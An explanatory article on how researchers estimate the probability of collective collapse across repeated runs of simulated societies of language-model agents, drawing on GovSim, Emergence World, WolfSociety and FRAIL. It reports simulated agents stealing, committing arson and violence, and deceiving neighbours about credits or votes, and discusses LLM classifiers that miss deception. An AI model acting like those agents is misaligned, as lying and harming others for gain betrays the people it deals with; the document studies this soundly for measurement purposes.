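# Estimating rare collapse across repeated simulations of language-model agent societies

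## Simulated societies of language-model agents and what one run produces

In a simulated society of language-model agents, several programs, called agents, share an artificial world, which may be a town, a market or a fishery. A large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses what each agent does next. The agents trade, talk, vote or harvest for a set number of simulated days or months while the simulator logs their actions. Researchers build these societies to study behaviour that arises only when agents respond to one another over a long period, and so does not appear in tests of a single model. Some societies fail as a whole, for example when the fishery runs out of fish or every inhabitant of the town dies. Estimating how often a given society fails requires many runs, because the same starting point can lead to failure in some runs and not in others.

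A *configuration* is everything that researchers fix before a simulation starts: models, prompts, number of agents, rules, resources and time limit. A *run* is one execution of a configuration, and its *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, messages and actions. The *horizon* is the simulated time after which the simulator stops a run. A *seed* is the number that fixes the simulator's random draws so that researchers can repeat them. *Collapse* is a collective failure that researchers define in advance, such as the extinction of the agents or the exhaustion of a shared resource.

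### How an agent observes, remembers and acts

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and returns a continuation. On its own, it keeps nothing between requests. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a loop of ordinary software that writes the prompt, reads the reply, carries out any action it contains and stores the result for later prompts.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) published the prompts of one such system, a simulated town, in *Emergence World*. The software builds a new prompt for each agent at the start of every turn. Some of the text is the same for all agents. The rest comes from a database and covers the time and weather, the other residents' locations, and the agent's role, relationships, stored memories, money and level of needs. One need is energy, which falls constantly, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. The model must reply with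 a tool call, a structured command to do something such as go to a place, send a message, vote on a proposal or steal another agent's credits. The software checks the command's preconditions (for example, agents can vote only inside the town hall) and executes it. The model then issues further commands until it ends the turn.

An agent's memory is therefore whatever text is put back into its prompt. The town has three stores for this text: a timestamped log of events, actions and dialogue, which the software fills automatically; a diary, which the agent writes; and a record of the agent's relations with every other agent, including past conflicts and levels of trust.

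Actions also change a state that all agents share. A theft moves credits, arson closes a building for four hours, and a proposal that passes the vote can change the rules or remove a resident. A message, such as a threat, goes into the recipient's memory. One agent's output therefore becomes part of another's input, through either the shared state or messages.

### Why two runs of one configuration diverge

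The simplest cause of differences between runs is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely fragments are drawn; at zero, the software always takes the most likely one. Akkil and colleagues left the temperature at each vendor's default, so the same agent with the same prompt could act differently in two runs. Even at zero, some variation can remain. Companies that host models process many customers' requests together in changing batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two almost equally likely fragments is chosen. A fixed seed therefore does not guarantee an identical trajectory.

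The order of events also matters. Agents in the town need credits to recharge their energy, so an agent whose credits are stolen just before it recharges is in far more danger than one robbed just after.

Feedback then enlarges these differences. In the town whose agents all ran on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, an agent called Blackbox punched an agent called Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent threatened Anchor and stole its credits. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules, and the retaliation continued for the rest of the run. The software added each blow to the memories it used to build the next prompts. If sampling had not produced the first punch, the later prompts would have been different, but nobody can tell from one run whether the town would have been calmer.

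Akkil and colleagues report that small differences on the first day grew into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week. Their published figures illustrate this compounding by comparing towns that ran on different models. Each model had one run, so the figures don't measure how far two runs of the same configuration diverge. A much simpler simulation provides better evidence on that question.

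### GovSim: five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. The models they tested are now history, but other researchers still use the design. Five agents share a resource over a horizon of 12 months. In the fishery scenario it is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately submit the catch they want, the software executes all five catches at once, and the agents see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and H(t) the total catch, then

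h(t+1) = min(100, 2 × (h(t) − H(t))).

Once the stock falls below 5 tons, the resource collapses and nobody can extract anything more. The other two scenarios, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same mathematics with different wording.

The agents can catch up to half the stock each month without reducing the next month's stock. When the lake is full, this limit is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Even a small excess can lead to collapse. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow back to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, and the fishery collapses.

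Piatti and colleagues used six metrics:

- survival time, the number of months for which the stock stays above the collapse level;
- survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months;
- total gain, the amount that an agent harvests over the run;
- efficiency, the group's harvest relative to the most it could have taken sustainably;
- equality, which derives from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, across the agents' total gains;
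- over-usage, the percentage of harvesting actions that exceed the sustainable threshold.

Of the six measures, only survival rate has no meaning for a single run. A researcher can compute the other five for each run and then average them.

The team ran each of the three scenarios with five seeds at temperature zero, for 15 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% (8 of 15 runs). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus survived in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the other models never reached the twelfth month. GPT-4o's mean survival time was 9.3 months. Since eight of its runs lasted all 12 months, the other seven must have averaged about six, so the mean falls between the two groups.

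Those 15 runs also mix three scenarios, and the models did better in the fishery than in the other two. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) had about 70 hours of computing time and tested only the fishery, with three runs per setup. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all 12 months in all three runs, and the smaller models from the original study failed within two months. The pattern of passes and failures matched the original. GPT-4o's three successes out of three do not contradict the 53.3%, because that figure also covers the two harder scenarios.

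Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within one group, and one mixture produced the clearest divergence between runs in the GovSim work. Three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, which on its own sustained the fishery every time, and two on GPT-4o-mini, which on its own emptied the lake in the first month. The first harvest comes before any discussion, so the two GPT-4o-mini agents overfished at once and cut back only after the others objected. The lake recovered and lasted 12 months in one run, but lasted only three and four months in the other two. A researcher who ran this configuration once could have reported either a stable society or a rapid collapse.

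They also show why the scenario's wording is part of the configuration. They rewrote the fishery as a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents must remove it, but kept the mathematical structure. GPT-4o-mini agents, which had lasted one month in the fishery, survived the full 12 months in every run of the house version.

A follow-up, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), used newer models and a harsher game. Every agent had to obtain seven units of fish per round, from its catch or its savings, or drop out permanently. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm tested eight models with five seeds each, for 40 runs per condition. In the standard game, with enough fish for everyone, 52.5% of the groups without lawmaking reached the end with nobody starved, against 75.0% of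 the groups with it. After correction for Rehm's six comparisons, the p-value is 0.211, so chance could easily account for the difference. The 52.5% is not comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3% from two years earlier, because the new game adds the seven-unit requirement and the figure pools eight models.

The results by model show that some configurations do nearly the same thing in every run while others split into opposite outcomes, and a single run cannot show which kind a configuration is. Without lawmaking, all five GPT-5.4 Mini groups completed the standard game with practically identical results, consistent with five agents each taking exactly the seven units they needed. Of the five Mistral Small 4 groups, three completed the game intact, and Rehm's averages imply that the other two lasted only about three rounds.

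### Emergence World: five towns, one published run each

Emergence World is far larger than GovSim. Its town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and its agents can amend a constitution by a 70% vote. Each agent starts with three credits and earns more by persuading its peers to award it grants. Akkil and colleagues compared five towns of ten agents over a 15-day horizon. The towns had identical roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The team picked fast, cheap model variants because the simulations involve so much text, so the results do not describe any vendor's best model.

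| Town | Agents alive at the end, of 10 | Key trait, in the authors' words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Stability |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Collapse |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Shared hallucination |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Dysfunction |
| Mixed | 3 | Complexity |

The Grok town lost its whole population within four days, amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini town died out with hardly any violence, and its agents never cast a vote. All ten agents in the Gemini town survived 15 days of rising crime.

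Each row of this table describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied between runs but the qualitative behaviour of each town was consistent. They report figures for only "one representative run per world". They do not say how many runs they did, how they chose the representative one or how much the number of survivors varied, and the logs they describe releasing are from the representative runs. If the Grok town did die out in every repeat while the Claude town never lost anyone, that would be real evidence of a difference between the two configurations. The only published support for this consistency is their own statement, and all six authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform.

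The paper makes no statistical claims about model rankings and presents its observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. It is less careful elsewhere, where it attributes a high crime count under identical rules to the model. One run per town is not enough to separate the model's effect from chance variation between runs.

Emergence AI's public announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, includes the same note about representative runs, but much of the coverage still treated the results as a contest. *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, half-jokingly called Claude the winner. International Business Times UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* contrasted Grok with "calmer rivals" and did not mention repeated runs. Fortune (2026) described Claude's simulation as the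 most socially stable and the only one to maintain both order and its entire population. That is accurate for the published runs, but a hasty reader could miss that Gemini's town also kept all ten agents.

OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) is a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the organisation's official view. It credits both Claude and Gemini with maintaining order, although Akkil and colleagues rate the violence in the Gemini town as extreme. The ranking of the towns also depends on the measure used. The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but it had the most confirmed cases of agents lying about their credits to get more from their neighbours, with 18, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's.

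If Emergence AI had run the Claude town 20 times and it had died out once, a representative run would still have shown all ten agents surviving, and every headline could have stayed the same. What should researchers report about the whole set of runs so that readers learn about the one collapse?

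## Deciding when a society has collapsed

The same runs can give very different collapse rates depending on what counts as a collapse. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues classified the five towns by hand, using a written rubric that defines collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operational before the 15 days are over. They labeled only the Grok town as collapsed, but the GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten agents and the mixed town lost seven. The number of collapsed towns is therefore one by the published labels, two if collapse means extinction, and three by the rubric's own population test.

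Some towns fit more than one category, and the team chose the best fit for each. That is enough to describe how the towns differed, but estimating the probability of collapse requires a yes-or-no test that doesn't depend on which other labels are available. The rubric even requires an intact population for "dysfunction", the label the GPT-5-mini town received.

### Kinds of collapse event

Collapse is clearest when a society cannot recover. An Emergence World town could in principle replace a few dead residents by voting to create new agents, but it cannot recover once all its residents are dead, because no one is left to vote. A GovSim lake also cannot recover once it falls below its 5-ton limit. Even in such cases, researchers have to choose a threshold, and it helps to have a reason for the choice. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents draw on a shared pool of $120 in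 units of $3. The pool counts as exhausted below $12 because it can no longer provide one unit for each agent.

A resource can outlast some of the agents who depend on it, so *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) counts a run as collapsed when the resource runs out or the first agent starves, whichever happens sooner. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 units per round. Five agents need 35 units per round, and four need 28. If the group has too little saved, one agent will starve, and the other four can then live on what the lake provides. This run counts as a collapse under the paper's definition, but it would count as a survival if collapse meant only an empty lake.

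Other events are threshold crossings, in which a measured quantity passes a limit and may later return. For example, a market can lose a fifth of its value one day and regain it the next. Researchers have to decide whether one such day counts as collapse or whether the loss must last.

A society can also do serious harm without losing any agents, as the Gemini town did. Its agents committed assaults, thefts and arson at a nearly constant rate for all 15 days. If collapse means extinction, this run counts as a success. Researchers who care about such harm need to define a separate event for it, such as more than a stated number of crimes per agent, and estimate that event's probability.

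### The horizon and the time of collapse

A run that reaches the horizon intact shows only that the society had not collapsed by then. Statisticians call such a run *right-censored* because any collapse would have come after the horizon, at an unknown time. If Emergence AI had stopped its towns after two days, it would have recorded no extinctions instead of two.

The length of a run can greatly affect the probability of collapse even when the daily risk is tiny. If a society has a 0.1% chance of collapsing on each day that it is still intact, about 3% of 30-day runs will collapse, compared with about 31% of one-year runs. A collapse probability is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the run. Researchers also cannot convert a 30-day figure into a one-year figure unless they know how the daily risk changes, and it may well not stay constant in a society where grudges and shortages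 build up.

A *survival curve* uses the time of each collapse as well as the final count. It plots the estimated probability that a society is still intact at each moment. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies one factor for every time at which a collapse occurred:

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that a run remains intact beyond time t is S(t) = product over collapse times up to t of (1 − collapses at that time / runs still intact and under observation just before it).

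In an example with 20 runs of a 12-month fishery, two runs collapse in month 3, so the survival curve drops to 18/20, or 0.90. In month 5 a software fault ends another run while its lake is still healthy, which leaves 17 runs under observation. Three of these collapse in month 8, and the curve drops to 0.90 × 14/17, or about 0.74. The estimated probability of collapse within 12 months is 26%. Treating the interrupted run as a survivor would give 25%, and the gap would widen with more interruptions.

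This method assumes that the interruptions were unrelated to the risk of collapse. If a run was interrupted because quarrelling agents had filled their prompts beyond the model's limit, the assumption fails and the estimated risk will probably be too low. When no run is interrupted, the curve ends at the share of runs that survived, but it also shows when the others collapsed.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) used survival curves for individual language-model agents. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end its run, or keep waiting for a larger one. About one in six of the 84,540 trajectories ended early. Roughly 6% of agents took the small reward at the first opportunity, so about a third of the failures happened then, which a final failure rate alone would not show. They also estimated the *hazard*, the chance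 that an agent fails at a given step if it has lasted until then. The same calculation also works for societies if each run supplies one collapse time.

The time of collapse also needs a definition, and could be the first death, the loss of half the population or the last death. Akkil and colleagues write that the Grok town lost its whole population within four days, but their daily totals of flagged actions begin on 29 March and still rise on 3 April, the sixth date in the record.

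Papers also measure "survival" differently. GovSim's survival rate is the percentage of runs in which the resource lasts to the end. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of the same game but reports the number of rounds the resource lasts, as a percentage of 12. On that measure, 50% survival could mean that every run collapsed halfway through.

### WolfSociety: a market with a severity score

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a financial society that counts as collapsed when a measure crosses a threshold. Between 100 and 2,000 agents exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. In the main scenario, a minority of harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme. They buy a thinly traded asset during the first days, promote it to the others for ten days, and then sell it to ordinary agents.

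The simulator computes a severity score for each day *t* from three measurements: the reach of the harmful messages (q), the dislocation of the price (d) and the stress on liquidity (L), meaning how hard it has become to trade without moving the price. The formula is

S(t) = max{0, min(q/0.55, max(d/0.21, L/0.85))}.

Dividing each measurement by its cutoff gives 1 when the measurement reaches the cutoff. The inner maximum takes the worse of the two market results, so only one of them needs to reach 1. The minimum then takes the lower of the social and market results, so both must reach 1 on the same day. A run's severity is its highest daily score, and the society has collapsed if that score is at least 1.

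Suppose q is 0.66, d is 0.105 and L is 0.34 on one day. The three ratios are then 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Harmful messages have spread past their cutoff, but the market is only halfway to its own, so the severity is 0.5. If d rises to 0.231 the next day while the reach stays the same, the price ratio and the severity both rise to 1.1, and the run counts as a collapse even if the market recovers the day after.

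Zhang and colleagues require both conditions because they want to measure a failure of the society, not an isolated harmful act. They would not count a case where a few traders with large orders shook the price while most agents had heard nothing, or one where a rumour reached most agents but nobody traded on it.

The experiments covered six society sizes at several harmful fractions, with twelve seeds per condition. The *collapse boundary* is the harmful fraction at which half of the runs collapse, estimated by linear interpolation between neighbouring test points. The width in the last column is the difference between the fractions at which 10% and 90% of runs collapse.

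| Agents | Harmful fraction at 50% collapse | Harmful agents at that point | 10–90% width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 | not available |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 | not available |

Larger societies collapsed at a smaller harmful fraction, but the number of harmful agents needed was higher, rising from about 5 to 44. Whether larger societies are more fragile therefore depends on how the number of harmful agents changes with size. When the team held that number fixed, severity was lower in larger societies. The transition from rare to frequent collapse was narrow, with a width between 0.013 and 0.028 of the population wherever the team could measure it, so a few more harmful agents could change the typical outcome.

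The figures for the two largest societies are the least secure. Their reported boundaries, 3.0% for 1,000 agents and 2.2% for 2,000, are also the highest fractions tested. With twelve seeds, that means six runs collapsed at the boundary in each case. If either society had collapsed in one fewer run, it would have had no boundary to report.

Zhang and colleagues describe the cutoffs as operational settings for the simulator, not real-world regulatory limits. They repeated the analysis with all three cutoffs multiplied by the same number, from 0.8 to 1.2. In every version, the boundary still fell overall as society size increased, though at different rates. But when the cutoffs were 10% stricter, the societies of 1,000 and 2,000 agents no longer reached 50% collapse anywhere in the tested range, and at 20% stricter, neither did the 500-agent society. The direction of the trend looks fairly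 robust, but whether a large society has a measured boundary can depend on a 10% change in the cutoffs.

This check moved all the cutoffs together, so it could not show which of them mattered most. A separate analysis showed that it was the reach of harmful messages. Taken alone, reach gave the same result across all six sizes, whereas neither price nor liquidity alone produced 50% collapse at any tested fraction. In practice, then, the boundary marks the point at which harmful messages spread far enough. Consistent with this, the collapse rate never reached 50% in another experiment, in which the simulator stopped harmful messages after their first hop through the network.

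Most agents in WolfSociety follow programmed rules for roles such as trend-following or risk-averse investor, rather than using a language model. At most five agents in a society of 100, and at most ten in a society of 2,000, use DeepSeek V3.2. These agents only adjust a few settings every five days, such as how strongly to promote the asset and whether to sell. Runs without a language model showed a similar decline in the boundary. WolfSociety is therefore a good example of how to define and measure a collective failure, but weaker evidence of how 2,000 conversing language-model agents would behave.

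### When a classifier decides

GovSim and WolfSociety calculate collapse from numbers inside the simulator, so anyone with the same log will reach the same verdict. But deception and collusion happen mostly in text, and researchers often use another language model to find them. Akkil and colleagues are also switching from labelling whole towns by hand to using a language model. Such a classifier can miss real cases and flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

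When collapse is rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs (0.1%) collapse, and that a classifier flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 runs. About 91% of its 1,099 flags are then false. A researcher who estimated the probability of collapse by counting flags would report 1.1%, eleven times the true value.

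A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers:

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the figures above, this gives (0.01099 + 0.99 − 1) / (1 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, the true rate. But researchers have to estimate the specificity from examples that people have checked, and at low rates a small error in that estimate greatly changes the result. If they put it at 99.2% instead of 99%, the corrected rate triples to 0.3%. If they put it at 98.8%, the rate becomes negative. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give, reducing the standard error from this source alone to half the true rate would take about 40,000 hand-checked intact runs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're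 Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which, with only three relevant labels for one film catalogue, three of four corrected rates fell below zero.

It is usually better to check the flags themselves, as Akkil and colleagues did in Emergence World. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions logged in the five towns and flag deception, among other things. They then compared every deception flag with the simulator's records of credit transfers, votes, proposals and actions. Of the 28 deception flags in the mixed town, the records confirmed 12, contradicted seven and were inconclusive for nine.

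The confirmed cases included an agent that announced that a new article of the constitution was in force when the vote had rejected it. Many false flags came from the classifier treating accusations as lies. For example, in the Gemini town it flagged a complaint that another agent had stolen five credits and set a fire, but the logs recorded both events. The unsettled cases were claims such as "I rewrote the ledger", which match nothing the simulator records.

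The audit also shows how errors accumulate when a verdict on a whole run depends on many small judgements. Across all towns, the team found 14 false deception flags, about 0.02% of the actions, but three of the five towns contained at least one. A rule that marked a run as failed after a single flagged action would therefore have faced false alarms in most runs, even though the classifier was right about nearly every action. Repetition also inflates the counts. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from only about six episodes, because one false claim sent to five neighbours counts five times.

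Checking flagged actions does not reveal the cases a classifier missed. The classifier did flag every punch, theft and arson committed with the dedicated commands, but Akkil and colleagues report no similar test for deception among the actions it left unflagged. Some batches of 50 actions also failed to process and were counted as harmless, so the team calls its counts lower bounds. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions, describes a language-model judge that found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, so a flag rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

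Researchers can correct for both kinds of error if they check the flagged runs against the logged state and also audit a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimate is then

(share of runs flagged × share of checked flags confirmed) + (share unflagged × share of audited unflagged runs that had collapsed).

Suppose the classifier in the earlier example catches only 80 of the 100 collapses. Checking all 1,079 flags removes the 999 false ones and leaves an estimated rate of 0.08%. The other 20 collapses are among the 98,921 unflagged runs. A random audit of 1,000 of these will most likely find none, and the estimate will stay at 0.08%. If the audit finds one, it counts as about 99 collapses, and the estimate jumps to 0.18%. The estimate is right on average, but a single audit can leave it well off the true rate of 0.1%.

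Auditing suspicious runs more often can reduce this noise. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes ways to do this for ordinary classifiers, and they also apply to simulated societies. Researchers could group the unflagged runs by how close they came to the classifier's cutoff, audit more of the close ones, and weight each audited run by the number of runs it represents. They would still need to audit some of the apparently safe runs, because the classifier can be wrong even when it is confident.

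An audit cannot settle a claim if the simulator kept no record of what happened. For the mixed town, we can say only that between 12 and 21 of the 28 flags were real. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by defining collapse in terms of quantities the software stores, such as the number of living agents, remaining stock or unpaid debts, and by deciding what to log before the first run.

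## Mean, quantile, tail mean, worst run and collapse probability compared

After defining collapse and scoring every run, researchers still have to summarize dozens or hundreds of runs in a few numbers. They usually report a mean, a quantile, a tail mean, the worst run or the share of runs that collapsed. That choice can reverse the ranking of two societies, even when everyone agrees on what happened in each run.

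### Two societies, 100 runs each

Suppose a researcher runs two societies 100 times each and gives every run a welfare score, where higher is better. Society A scores 0.70 every time. Society B scores 0.75 in 97 runs and collapses in the other three, which score 0.

If X₁, …, Xₙ are the scores of n runs, the five summaries are:

- mean = (X₁ + … + Xₙ) / n;
- quantile at level q = the smallest score x for which at least a share q of the runs score x or less;
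- tail mean at level q = the average score of the worst share q of the runs;
- worst run = min(X₁, …, Xₙ);
- collapse rate = number of collapsed runs / n, which estimates the collapse probability.

For a severity score, where higher is worse, the researcher would take the 95% quantile instead of the 5% quantile, average the highest 5% of scores, and report the maximum.

| Summary | Question it answers | Society A | Society B | Better society |
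|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How much welfare does a run produce on average? | 0.70 | 0.7275 | B |
| 5% quantile | What score do about 95% of runs reach? | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| 5% tail mean | How bad are the worst 5% of runs on average? | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| Worst run | What is the worst result so far? | 0.70 | 0 | A |
| Collapse rate | How often does the society collapse? | 0% | 3% | A |

B has the higher mean because its small gains in many runs outweigh its large losses in a few. B does better than A by 0.05 in each of 97 runs, a total gain of 4.85, and worse by 0.70 in each of three runs, a total loss of 2.10.

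The 5% quantile misses B's three collapses because they are its three worst runs, and the quantile is its fifth-worst run, an intact one that scores 0.75. The 3% quantile would be 0. The 5% quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the collapses are, and would still be 0.75 if those three runs had scored 0.60 or minus 100. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), a comparison of the measures that banks use, treats this as a serious deficiency, but notes that it also makes the quantile more robust than the alternatives.

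The tail mean includes the runs beyond the quantile. B's worst five runs are three zeros and two scores of 0.75, which average 0.30. The result depends heavily on the share of runs chosen. B's tail mean is 0 over the worst 3% of runs, 0.525 over the worst 10%, and 0.70, equal to A's, over the worst 45%. Over all runs, the tail mean is the mean. A tail mean reported without its share is therefore incompletely defined.

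The collapse rate reflects only B's three collapses, not the extra welfare in the other 97 runs. It also doesn't measure how severe a collapse is, so a town that loses six of its ten agents counts the same as one that loses all ten if both fall below the threshold.

The worst run differs from the other summaries because it depends on how many runs the researcher made. If each run collapses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs include at least one collapse is

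1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a collapse probability of 3%, ten runs include at least one collapse 26% of the time, and 100 runs do 95% of the time. In the other 74% of ten-run experiments, B's worst run would score 0.75, higher than A's. Additional runs can never improve the worst score, so a team that runs more simulations will tend to report a lower one. Comparing the worst runs of two societies is fair only if both had the same number of runs. Even then, a reader cannot tell from the worst run whether collapse happens once in ten runs or once in a thousand.

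### FRAIL: bank runs, debts and crowdfunding

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, report both welfare and success, so their results show how two of these summaries behave in societies of current language models. Their framework, FRAIL, contains three financial games:

- In the bank run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money.
- In debt rollover, eight lenders whose loans fall due at different times choose between demanding repayment and extending the loan.
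- In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14 units to launch.

The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. Once the cash is gone, the bank must sell about 1.18 units of assets to pay out one unit. Those assets would have been worth 1.33 at maturity, when the bank would have owed the depositor only 1.114, so each such withdrawal costs the bank about 0.22 units. The bank becomes insolvent when withdrawals exceed 8.48 of the 15 units deposited. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, although everyone would earn more if all stayed.

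Fu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All the agents in a run used the same model. Each agent stated a probability for its action, such as a 20% chance of withdrawing, and the simulator drew the action from it. The team ran a baseline, in which agents could not communicate or make agreements, and three arrangements that let agents commit to staying. The main experiment had 420 runs, five for each combination of model, game and arrangement.

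In one arrangement, participants led a coalition. A depositor who joined could not withdraw while the commitment lasted and had to give notice before leaving. Members could see how much money the group had committed and could vote to announce the total to outsiders. In another, the bank, borrower or project founder offered to pay agents who made a binding commitment.

The team reports success beside a welfare score. This score adds up all the participants' payoffs and rescales the total so that 0 is the worst outcome for that game and 1 is the best:

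welfare score = (total payoff − worst total) / (best total − worst total).

| Game and arrangement | Failed runs, of 35 | Mean welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| Bank run, baseline | 27 (77%) | 0.215 |
| Bank run, coalitions | 9 (26%) | 0.737 |
| Debt rollover, baseline | 29 (83%) | 0.168 |
| Debt rollover, coalitions | 15 (43%) | 0.555 |
| Crowdfunding, baseline | 8 (23%) | 0.792 |
| Crowdfunding, coalitions | 5 (14%) | 0.921 |
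| Crowdfunding, paid commitments | 1 (3%) | 0.819 |

In the bank run, the mean score is only slightly below the survival rate, which is one minus the failure rate. A failing bank sells its remaining assets at the same discount it accepted for earlier sales, so the total payoff doesn't depend on when the bank fails, and every failed run scores 0. Surviving runs score close to 1.

The 5% quantile, the 5% tail mean and the worst run do not show the fall in failures from 77% at baseline to 26% with coalitions. All three are 0 in both conditions, because far more than 5% of the bank runs scored 0 in each.

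Crowdfunding is different because a failed campaign can be nearly harmless. Backers who never pledge keep earning 3% interest per round. A campaign with no pledges counts as a failure but still scores about 0.64 by the paper's formulas. All five Claude Sonnet 5 campaigns failed at baseline, with a mean score of 0.630. With paid commitments, all five launched, but the mean fell to 0.588. Pledged money earns no interest before launch, so a late launch can leave the group worse off than no campaign.

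In crowdfunding, the two summaries even give different best arrangements, since paid commitments had the fewest failures but coalitions had the highest mean welfare. Projects with coalitions launched after 1.3 rounds on average, compared with 3.3 for paid commitments. All five coalition failures came from Claude Sonnet 5. If failure means only that backers keep their savings, the mean is probably the better guide, though the failure rate may matter more to a founder whose project never starts.

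Failure rates also varied widely between models. The 26% rate for coalitions in the bank run is an average over seven models. Five never failed, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in four of five runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra failed in all five. With only five runs per model, each model's rate is rough, and Fu and colleagues treat the rankings within each combination as descriptive. In debt rollover, unpaid agreements organised by the borrower did better than coalitions, with 13 failures compared with 15.

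Failures in FRAIL are common because the team set the financial parameters so that uncoordinated agents would probably fail. The baseline bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs with more cash and better returns. FRAIL is therefore useful for comparing summary statistics, but it is not evidence about rare collapse. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would probably not have appeared in FRAIL's 420 runs.

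### Tail risk and trimmed averages in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error with a numerical reward, faced the same problem before language-model societies existed. Two training runs of the same algorithm can end with very different results, and each run can take a lot of compute.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring risk separately from typical performance. They borrowed the tail mean from finance and applied it to the final scores of repeated training runs and to repeated executions of an already trained program. The second use is closer to repeated runs of an agent society, where the models usually stay fixed and only the course of events varies.

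The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. On simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best medians but did relatively poorly on every reliability measure after training. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari data had only five training runs per game, so a 5% tail mean is just the worst run and adds little information.

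Chan and colleagues define the tail mean as the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. This definition works for scores that vary continuously but can fail when many runs have the same score, as often happens when a society either survives intact or collapses. Society B's 5% quantile is 0.75, and all 100 of its runs score 0.75 or less, so the formula would average all of them and give 0.7275, the ordinary mean.

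*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* gives a version that handles ties. If x is the quantile at level q and F(x) is the share of runs scoring x or less, then

tail mean = (1/q) × (sum of scores at or below x) / n + (1 − F(x)/q) × x.

For society B, the first term is 0.7275/0.05 = 14.55 and the second is (1 − 1/0.05) × 0.75 = −14.25. Their sum is 0.30, which matches the average of the five worst runs. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* also shows that the simpler definition can break down when the distribution has jumps. For example, the combined risk of two holdings can then exceed the sum of their separate risks, which should never happen.

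The tail measures are still in use. For example, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the tail mean to repeated runs of trained programs that defend computer networks.

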